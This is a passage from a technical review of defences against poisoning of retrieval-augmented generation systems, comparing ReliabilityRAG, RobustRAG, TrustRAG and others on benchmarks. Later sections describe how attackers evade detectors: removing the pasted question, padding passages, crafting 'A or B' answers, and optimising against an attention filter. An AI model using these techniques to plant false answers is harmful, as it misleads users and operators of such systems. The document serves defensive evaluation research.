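Suppose a system retrieves ten passages, seven of which support the true answer and three another answer. In the worst case, each of m poisoned passages displaces one that supports the true answer and adds a vote for the rival. The true answer then wins only if

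7 − m > 3 + m

With one poisoned passage, the true answer wins the vote 6 to 4. With two, the vote is tied 5 to 5, and with three, the attacker's answer wins 6 to 4. To win against m poisoned passages, the true answer needs an original lead of more than 2m votes.

An actual attack may do less damage. Planted passages push out the lowest-ranked results, and if the bottom two supported the rival answer, replacing them would leave the vote at 7 to 3. An attacker who used two passages to promote a third answer would also lose, with 2 votes against 5 for the correct answer and 3 for the rival.

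Voting can't help when planted passages supply most of the answers. In PoisonedRAG's main experiments, planted passages made up almost all of the top five retrieved, so a vote would nearly always have chosen the false answer. For the same reason, RobustRAG's certified accuracy fell to zero when the attacker controlled five of ten passages.

Retrieving more passages can help correct passages outnumber planted ones, but only if enough of the additional passages contain the answer. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) report in *ReliabilityRAG* that Google results for Natural Questions contained the answer word for word in 31% of cases. If that share held at every rank, a system facing five planted passages would need to retrieve at least 22 passages for the correct ones to outnumber them. The attacker could then plant a few more. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, accuracy and certified accuracy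 both rose as the number of passages grew from 2 to 20, but the gains were smaller beyond 10.

### ReliabilityRAG: the largest set without contradictions

ReliabilityRAG, presented at NeurIPS 2025, also begins with a separate answer from each document, but it uses those answers only to decide which documents to trust. After removing documents that lead to "I don't know", it takes three further steps:

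1. A small model trained to compare statements checks every pair of answers. If it judges that two answers contradict each other, the software draws a link between their documents.
2. The software finds the largest set of documents with no links between them, known as a maximum independent set. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.
3. The generator reads the full text of the chosen documents together and answers the question.

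In the voting example with two poisoned passages, both sides have five documents, so rank breaks the tie. The software compares the best-ranked document in each set first. A set with ranks 1, 7, 8, 9 and 10 therefore beats one with ranks 2 to 6, and an attacker with the top result could win.

Shen and colleagues argue that rank is a useful sign of reliability in web search because search engines have spent more than two decades fighting manipulation. That argument doesn't apply to a private knowledge base, where rank usually reflects only similarity to the question, which attackers can easily raise. For company documents, Shen and colleagues suggest instead using the author's seniority, the date of the last update or how often people open the file.

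### ReliabilityRAG's guarantee, results and cost

If the contradiction checker never makes a mistake and fewer than half the documents are planted, the largest consistent set contains exactly the honest documents. With an imperfect checker, the guarantee covers only attacks on up to a fifth of the documents, and the probability that the chosen set contains no planted document approaches 1 as the number of documents grows.

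The conditions on the checker are strict. With 20 documents, four of them planted, one choice of the theorem's constants requires that the checker wrongly report a contradiction between honest answers less than 1.6% of the time, and miss less than about 25% of contradictions between honest and planted ones. The checker in the experiments was 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one. Those scores combine every type of error, so they don't show whether it meets the 1.6% limit.

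Simulations were more encouraging. When the checker had a 5% rate of false contradictions and missed 20% or 40% of real ones, planted documents seldom entered the chosen set until they made up about three of ten documents or seven of 20. But both the theorem's proof and the simulations assume that the checker's errors are independent, and an attacker could break that assumption by writing one answer that the checker fails to recognise as contradicting any of the honest ones.

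The next table shows results with GPT-4o-mini, ten documents and one planted false text. The biography scores are a language model's ratings out of 100.

| Method | RealtimeQA, no attack | RealtimeQA, false text ranked first | RealtimeQA, false text ranked tenth | Biographies, no attack | Biographies, false text ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 77% | 45% | 55% | 81 | 75 |
| RobustRAG (keywords) | 71% | 67% | 68% | 61 | 61 |
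| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% | 80 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG did much better on biographies because its generator reads whole documents, while RobustRAG's works from a list of words. It was also more accurate when several documents were planted. When the attacker controlled the four lowest-ranked of ten documents, its accuracy on RealtimeQA with Mistral 7B was about 52%, compared with 26% for RobustRAG. For that test, Shen and colleagues had replaced irrelevant documents with ones that contained the answer, so an ordinary search would return fewer legitimate documents containing it.

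With Mistral 7B and ten documents, the defense raised the median response time from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds. Most of the added time went into generating the separate answers. Finding the largest consistent set took less than a millisecond, but the number of possible sets doubles with each extra document, so this search becomes impractical for hundreds of documents.

For larger collections, ReliabilityRAG draws 20 random samples of two documents each, favouring higher-ranked ones, then generates an answer from each sample and checks the answers for contradictions. With 50 documents, it took 1.32 seconds to respond, compared with 0.25 seconds for plain RAG. Sampling works well when the planted document is ranked low, but poorly when it is ranked first. On RealtimeQA, a planted document ranked first was among the chosen documents for 61% of questions, versus 0.8% for one ranked last.

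Shen and colleagues also tried to fool the contradiction checker by making the planted document support "A or B", where A is the true answer and B the false one. The checker rarely detects a conflict between "A or B" and "A". This raised the 61% to 72%, but accuracy did not fall, because the generator usually chose A when other documents supported it. Shen and colleagues did not test a document that supports the true answer when the model reads it alone but the false one when the model reads it with other documents. Such a document could pass the check and then mislead the generator. RobustRAG, in its default setting, avoids this risk by never showing the model two passages together.

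### Guarantees about something other than the answer

Newer methods offer different guarantees. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) embeds many small combinations of the retrieved passages and looks for the tightest group that contains more than half of these combinations. The method requires most combinations to be free of planted passages. Ten passages, for example, form 45 pairs. Two planted passages leave 28 clean pairs, a majority, but three leave only 21.

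Their theorem limits how far planted text can move the embedding of the combined passages. It doesn't guarantee that the answer will be correct, since a small change in an embedding could still replace one name with another. In one test with a fifth of the retrieved passages poisoned, attacks succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate open model to measure how each passage changes that model's internal state, and removes passages whose effect is far from that of the majority. Quan and colleagues prove that no planted passage remains if honest passages are in the majority and the effects of the two kinds are clearly separated. The guarantee depends mostly on the second condition, which they acknowledge some false documents may not meet.

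### Comparing passages with the model's own knowledge

A model can also check retrieved claims against what it learned in training, as TrustRAG does after its clustering step. AstuteRAG has the model write down relevant information from its training, then compares this with the retrieved passages and consolidates the two. FaithfulRAG uses the model's knowledge to check retrieved claims fact by fact.

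Wang and colleagues tested both with one planted passage per question. The table shows attack success rates on Natural Questions, counting answers that treat the false claim as at least plausible. PURPOSE, their own attack, presents the false answer as a recent change.

| System | DeepSeek-V3.2, PoisonedRAG | DeepSeek-V3.2, PURPOSE | GPT-5.2, PoisonedRAG | GPT-5.2, PURPOSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
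| Plain RAG | 52% | 82% | 52% | 69% |
| AstuteRAG | 11% | 61% | 9% | 11% |
| FaithfulRAG | 55% | 80% | 51% | 76% |

AstuteRAG was very effective against PoisonedRAG, whose passages flatly contradict what the model knows. A planted passage can avoid this contradiction by claiming that the facts have since changed. DeepSeek often accepted such updates, while GPT-5.2 rejected most of them. On HotpotQA, the PARADOX attack still succeeded 41% of the time against GPT-5.2 with AstuteRAG, compared with 96% for plain RAG.

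Without an attack, AstuteRAG raised DeepSeek's accuracy on Natural Questions from 73% to 89%. But this benchmark favours methods that rely on the model's memory, because models can answer many of its questions without retrieval.

### Would these methods reject true news?

A model's stored knowledge stops changing when training ends, as *Tug-of-War within A Decade* (2026) points out, so a true report of a later event can look just like a planted one. A defense that rejects every unfamiliar change would defeat much of the purpose of RAG. Shen and colleagues did not set out to measure this drawback, but their results without an attack suggest that it is real.

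| Model | RealtimeQA, plain RAG | RealtimeQA, AstuteRAG | Natural Questions, plain RAG | Natural Questions, AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 43% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77% | 60% | 67% | 59% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 66% | 58% | 62% |

With two of the three models, AstuteRAG lost much more accuracy on current events than on Natural Questions. Those models may have relied too heavily on memorized knowledge, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes, such as mistakes in the consolidation step. Mistral 7B had little useful memorized knowledge. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, it answered only 8% of RealtimeQA questions correctly without documents, compared with 30% of Natural Questions.

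One reply to the objection is that the model's memory should be one source among several, without the power to overrule the others. AstuteRAG works this way in principle, and Llama's results show that this approach need not reduce accuracy on news. But a model tends to rely on memory for well-known facts and on documents when it is unsure, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Relying on documents makes sense if they are trustworthy, but it gives planted text the most influence on the topics the model has learned least about.

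Another defense is to compare the retrieved passages with each other, as RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG do. This works for private facts the model never learned, but voting can also reject correct information that is new. On the day a company replaces its chief executive, seven old pages may name the predecessor and three new ones the successor, so the majority would be wrong.

Wang and colleagues recommend checking where a claim came from and when it was made. An announcement on a company's own website could then outweigh any number of older articles. But the date has to come from a record the attacker can't edit. Xiang and colleagues leave timestamps out of their defense because attackers can manipulate them.

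### Training the generator to judge its sources

Teaching a model to sort useful documents from irrelevant ones doesn't necessarily protect it from hostile ones. InstructRAG has the model explain which documents help before it answers. In 2025, Shen and colleagues tested a version that teaches this through examples in the prompt. With Llama 3.2 3B, one planted instruction ranked first among the retrieved documents reduced accuracy on RealtimeQA from 66% to 7%. The same attack reduced plain RAG's accuracy from 64% to 48%.

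Training a model to avoid bad evidence helped a little in one recent experiment. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on questions whose search results mixed sound evidence with false summaries, outdated facts and planted instructions. The model received a reward of 1 for a correct and complete answer that used none of the bad material, −1 for using any of it, and 0 for other failures such as refusing to answer. Long responses lowered the reward.

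On 325 test questions, the share of answers that met the full standard rose from 22.5% to 26.5% after training with a language model as the judge, and to 25.5% after training with fixed rules. Neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The model followed planted instructions in 5.1% of cases before training and 5.8% or 6.5% afterwards, so training did not make it more resistant to them.

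The scores are low partly because the test was strict. The original model answered correctly and completely 85% of the time, but the evaluation also searched its reasoning for forbidden phrases, and could penalise it for mentioning a false claim while considering it. The model was also small and its training brief, so the result is weak evidence of what a leading laboratory could achieve. For planted instructions, more specialised training has done better in some tests, as SecAlign did against jamming.

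A smaller test by Chen and colleagues shows how this training could go wrong. When search results mixed useful evidence with unsafe text, Qwen3.5-4B rejected everything 55% of the time, and the larger 9B version did so 70% of the time. A model that becomes more suspicious but no better at telling useful evidence from unsafe text would be easier to jam.

### Questions that need several passages

Answering from each passage separately can fail when the answer depends on combining facts from several passages. Suppose a user asks who founded the company that makes a certain drug. One passage names the company, and another names the company's founder without mentioning the drug. Neither passage answers the question alone, so the model should respond "I don't know" for each. RobustRAG then has no keywords to count, and ReliabilityRAG discards both documents, even though together they contain the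 answer.

RobustRAG can put several neighbouring passages in each group, but this weakens the protection. If ten passages are in random order and split into groups of two, a given pair has a one-in-nine chance of being in the same group. Groups of five raise this chance to four in nine but leave only two groups, so one planted passage can corrupt half of the groups' answers.

Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage could answer. For questions that need more than one, they suggest splitting the question into parts and applying RobustRAG to each, but they did not test this. The drug question would become "Which company makes the drug?" and "Who founded that company?" If each step were right 90% of the time, independently of the other, both would be right only 81% of the time. An attacker could also send the second search to the wrong company by corrupting only the first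 step.

Letting the model exchange information between passages may reduce the loss. In MADAM-RAG, several copies of a model debate the retrieved documents. Wang and colleagues tested it with DeepSeek-V3.2 and no attack. MADAM-RAG was 14 percentage points less accurate than plain RAG on HotpotQA, where questions usually require several passages, and 11 points less accurate on Natural Questions, where they usually don't. With 100 questions per dataset, this 3-point difference is too small to show that MADAM-RAG loses more accuracy when a question requires combining facts. AstuteRAG, which consolidates the passages, scored 3 points higher than plain RAG on HotpotQA with DeepSeek-V3.2 but 7 points lower with GPT-5.2.

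## How well do the defences hold up in tests?

Most defences stop some attacks but have almost no effect on others. In the largest comparison, the defence that stopped the most attacks also made many ordinary answers worse. Several detectors depend heavily on features of the test passages that an attacker can easily change. Few researchers have tested a defence against an attacker who knows how it works.

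### Seven defenses on one benchmark

RAG Security Bench, which Zhang and colleagues used to compare 13 attacks, also covers seven defences. Four of them change the prompt or the way the system answers: paraphrasing the question before the search, InstructRAG, RobustRAG and AstuteRAG. Two are detectors, one with a threshold for perplexity and the other with a threshold for embedding length. The seventh, TrustRAG, filters the passages and also changes the prompt. The table shows attack success rates on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini as the generator.

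| Defense | Black-box PoisonedRAG | Planted instruction | CorruptRAG-AK | Order to refuse | Text that makes the question seem unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 94% | 88% | 85% | 87% |
| Paraphrasing | 62% | 93% | 83% | 88% | 97% |
| InstructRAG | 57% | 41% | 62% | 7% | 0% |
| RobustRAG | 31% | 28% | 26% | 53% | 11% |
| AstuteRAG | 58% | 42% | 69% | 8% | 1% |
| Perplexity | 60% | 94% | 89% | 85% | 88% |
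| Embedding length | 61% | 94% | 89% | 85% | 87% |
| TrustRAG | 5% | 3% | 4% | 1% | 1% |

InstructRAG and AstuteRAG nearly eliminated the refusal attacks but hardly weakened PoisonedRAG. Both let the model fall back on its own knowledge, which works well against a text that offers no competing answer but less well against several passages that give the same false answer. The number of planted passages probably matters a great deal. When Wang and colleagues planted only one passage per question, AstuteRAG worked well against PoisonedRAG.

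RobustRAG worked better against attacks that plant false answers than against attacks that instruct the model to refuse. It also caused the system to decline 14% of the questions in the Phantom test, even though Phantom's passages never reached the top five retrieved in this setup and had no effect on the undefended system.

On Natural Questions, neither detector changed any attack's success rate by more than four percentage points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the variety of texts in a large knowledge base, which makes it hard to choose a threshold. On HotpotQA, the perplexity filter helped against some optimised gibberish, cutting AgentPoison's success rate from 100% to 57% and BadRAG's from 30% to 1%.

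TrustRAG kept attack success rates low, but it also made the system less accurate. Without an attack or a defence, the system answered 92% of the HotpotQA target questions correctly. With TrustRAG, it answered between 56% and 61% correctly under the seven attacks that plant a false answer. According to the logs, the filter often removed all five passages even when all were harmless, which left the model to answer from memory.

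### A stronger attack behind a reranker

Yang and colleagues tested three of these defenses in a system that already had a reranker. The table shows attack success rates on Natural Questions with the MiniLM reranker and Llama 3 8B. The last two rows show results for the attack they designed to get past rerankers.

| Attack | Reranker only | With paraphrasing | With RobustRAG | With TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
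| False text without the question | 27.6% | 24.2% | 24.0% | 19.8% |
| Black-box PoisonedRAG | 34.8% | 30.4% | 28.8% | 21.8% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 27.2% | 24.4% | 24.4% | 18.8% |
| New attack, black-box | 63.0% | 53.0% | 62.4% | 36.0% |
| New attack, white-box | 72.2% | 63.8% | 69.2% | 48.0% |

RobustRAG made almost no difference to the new attack. The white-box passages filled an average of 4.2 of the five places in the context, far more than RobustRAG's guarantee covers. TrustRAG helped more, but much less than it did in RAG Security Bench, even against PoisonedRAG. Yang and colleagues used a smaller generator, which may know fewer of the answers, and counted an attack as successful whenever the first sentence of the response contained the target answer.

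Both defences were much slower than the reranker alone, which took 3.4 minutes to answer 100 questions. TrustRAG took 16.8 minutes and RobustRAG took 25.3. On average, a user would wait about 10 seconds for an answer with TrustRAG and 15 with RobustRAG, instead of two.

The black-box passages had a higher average perplexity than clean ones (55 compared with 32), but the distributions overlapped so much that any threshold would miss many planted passages or remove many clean ones. Yang and colleagues did not measure the perplexity of the white-box passages, whose misspellings might make them easier to spot.

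### Failures that a defense introduces

A defense can prevent some false answers and cause others. Dahal and Xiong therefore collected four answers to each question: with and without planted passages, and with and without the defense. They define the net benefit as

N = P − J

P is the share of poisoned questions on which the defence removes the attacker's target answer, and J is the share on which the target answer appears only with the defence. H is the change in target answers when nobody has planted anything.

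With one planted passage per HotpotQA question, the researchers' version of TrustRAG prevented 20 target answers out of 100 but introduced 20 others, so the net reduction (N) was zero. In a clean system, the defence made the attacker's answer appear 12 percentage points more often (H). These figures come from string matching, however. When the researchers read the 40 changed pairs of answers, they confirmed 16 of the preventions but only 6 of the introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the model had mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it.

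Changing the scoring rule can reverse the ranking of two defences. On Natural Questions with one planted passage, the target string appeared in 46 answers with TrustRAG and 42 with a keyword method adapted from RobustRAG. A second language model judged that 7 of the TrustRAG answers endorsed the false claim, compared with 20 for the keyword method.

A simple warning in the prompt to be careful with unreliable evidence raised the number of answers that endorsed the false claim from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. Dahal and Xiong could not establish how much TrustRAG reduced accuracy, because the judging model gave no clear verdict on 147 of TrustRAG's 200 answers to clean HotpotQA questions.

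### Detectors that depend on how the test was built

Black-box PoisonedRAG pastes the target question into every planted passage, so a detector can score well by recognising the question, without detecting anything false. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences in *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026). At least eight used passages that contained the question, and another five used passages that stood out by their length or repetition.

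They then deleted the pasted question from PoisonedRAG's own passages and changed nothing else. The retriever still selected 93% of them, though from a collection of only 24,295 documents. The next table shows how several filters did on the same sets of ten candidate passages. False alarms are legitimate passages that a filter removed.

| Filter | Planted passages missed, with the question | Planted passages missed, without it | False alarms, with the question | False alarms, without it |
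|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| RAGuard (the 2025 method) | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| TrustRAG's clustering step | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| RAGDefender, which also looks for groups of similar passages | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5% | 11.7% |
| ReliabilityRAG's contradiction check | 93.5% | 86.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| Check for the question's wording only | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5% | 2.3% |

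The last row, which is not a serious defense, beat the published filters on the original passages. RAGuard lost most of its ability to detect planted text once the question was removed. The two clustering methods held up better because PoisonedRAG's five passages still resemble each other. ReliabilityRAG's check did badly because up to half of the ten candidates were planted and agreed with each other, so the largest consistent set was often the attacker's.

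When Kumar and Sahaym padded planted passages to a normal length with shuffled words, TrustRAG's clustering step missed 82.7% of them on medical questions, up from 0% without the padding. They measured whether the passages got through the filter, not whether the generator then gave the false answer. They also wrote their own versions of most of the filters and tested each on 40 questions per collection.

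The number of planted passages can matter as much as their wording. Dahal and Xiong tested two detectors that look for an unusual spread in the retrieval scores, with thresholds meant to give false alarms on 1% of clean questions. On HotpotQA, each caught 59 of 60 target answers when there was one planted passage and none of 96 when there were five. A single planted passage scores conspicuously higher than the others, but five can fill the context and leave no gap in the scores. GuardRAG has the opposite weakness, since it never removes a group of fewer than three passages.

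### Attackers who know the defense

An adaptive attacker knows how a defence works and changes the attack to get around it. Researchers learned to test defences against such attackers in earlier work on fooling machine-learning models. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Carlini and Wagner broke ten detection methods by optimising against the signal each one measured. Tramèr and others later broke thirteen more defences with attacks designed for each.

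TriShieldRAG screens documents before indexing, reranks the retrieved ones by trust, and compares answers from three models made by different companies. On Natural Questions, it cut the success rate of ordinary PoisonedRAG passages from 79% to 1%. Mohanty and colleagues then removed the question pasted into each passage and gave each document a plausible title. All 500 documents passed the screening, and the attack succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% on an undefended system.

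Leaving out the question reduced the attack's success rate against the undefended system from 79% to 56%. But the other two layers didn't make up for the failure of the first. All three models read the same poisoned passages, so they tended to make the same mistake. In one test they agreed at a rate of 0.96 while the attack succeeded almost 99% of the time.

A defense that Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, developed was harder to evade. Their AV Filter measures how much attention the generator gives each passage while it writes the answer, and removes passages that receive far more than the others. To get around it, the attacker searches for a passage that minimises

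L₁ + λL₂

L₁ is low when the model is likely to give the target answer, L₂ is the variance in attention across passages, and λ is 0.1. Removing the words that attract attention lowers L₂ but usually raises L₁, so the attacker needs replacements that keep both low.

These attacks succeeded at most 35% of the time. They took up to 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) per question and required access to the model's internals and the exact honest passages. With only 20 questions per dataset, a measured rate of 35% is compatible with a true rate of about 18% to 57%. The filter also assumes that planted passages are a minority. *InceptionRAG*, a later attack, spreads its influence over several harmless-looking passages to smooth out the attention pattern. According to *InceptionRAG* (2026), the attack had the highest success rate in most of the settings tested, which included the AV Filter and FilterRAG.

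How much an adaptive test reveals depends on how resourceful its attacker is. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) introduced the RAGuard method in the table above and tested it on planted passages that GPT-4 or human writers had reworded. RAGuard remained highly effective on all five datasets. In Kumar and Sahaym's version of the test, deleting one sentence did far more damage, even though it is a simpler change than rewording a passage.

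Tailoring an attack to a defence doesn't always help the attacker. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* tested three attacks, each designed for one layer of a defence, and none beat the ordinary attack against the full system. With only the last layer active, the attack designed for it got 17 of 213 records through, compared with 5 for the ordinary attack. But an attack designed for a layer that was switched off got 18 through, so the increase can't be attributed to knowledge of the defence.

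Mohanty and colleagues point out that neither FilterRAG nor RevPRAG was tested against an attacker who adapts to the property the defense detects. Kumar and colleagues have yet to test RAGuard, their July 2026 method, against the ordinary PoisonedRAG attack. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) found that larger rerankers kept out more planted passages, but ran its adaptive attack only against the smallest one. Yang and colleagues tuned their attack to the reranker, not to RobustRAG or TrustRAG, so an attacker who also adapted to those defenses might do better than the 69.2% and 48.0% they reported.

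### False alarms in a large knowledge base

Suppose an operator scans the whole Natural Questions knowledge base, which has 2,681,468 clean passages, after an attacker has added five. The detector catches all five and has a false-alarm rate of 1%:

- Clean passages flagged: 2,681,468 × 0.01 ≈ 26,800
- Planted passages flagged: 5
- Share of flags that are correct: 5 / 26,805 ≈ 0.02%

A reviewer would have to read about 5,400 flagged passages to find each planted one. Automatically deleting every flagged passage would remove 1% of the knowledge base, possibly including the only source for some answers.

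Screening only the retrieved passages produces few false positives. If the system retrieves ten passages for a question and five are planted, the same detector wrongly flags an average of 0.05 legitimate passages. Any legitimate passage it flags also stays in the knowledge base for other questions.

However, most questions are not under attack, and the filter runs on those too. If it wrongly removes 1% of clean passages and its errors are independent, the chance of losing at least one of ten clean passages is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. At the 6.5% false-alarm rate that Kumar and Sahaym measured for RAGuard, that chance would be 49%. Losing one passage often does no harm, but it can remove the answer when only one document contains it.

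### What a sound test should report

A test should measure the defended system's accuracy without an attack, on questions the model can't answer from memory. Otherwise, a filter that discards every passage can score well. Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released code on the five passages that PoisonedRAG's standard setup retrieves, and the code returned an empty context for 84 of 100 questions.

Researchers should measure a detector's false-alarm rate at the threshold the operator would use. Of the 21 evaluations in Kumar and Sahaym's survey, 12 did not report this rate. To compare detectors fairly, researchers should set them to the same false-alarm rate. They should also report response times and the number of model calls. RobustRAG slowed Yang and colleagues' system at least twice as much as it had in its developers' test, so operators need measurements from a setup like their own.

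Tests with an adaptive attacker should try more than one change to the poisoned passages, because different detectors rely on different clues. Researchers must also check that the altered passages still reach the context and produce the false answer. When Kumar and Sahaym removed the question from medical passages and padded them to a normal length, their own detector missed every passage that the retriever selected. But the retriever selected only 18% of the altered passages, so the attack was much weaker overall than it would seem from the miss rate.

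Tests should use a model and a knowledge base that resemble those in real applications. The main results of RAG Security Bench and of Yang and colleagues' study come from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B, both released in 2024. A realistic test would use a current model with a reranker, and documents that were not in the model's training data. It would vary the number of planted passages from one to at least five, and include some questions that many unpoisoned documents answer and some that only one answers.
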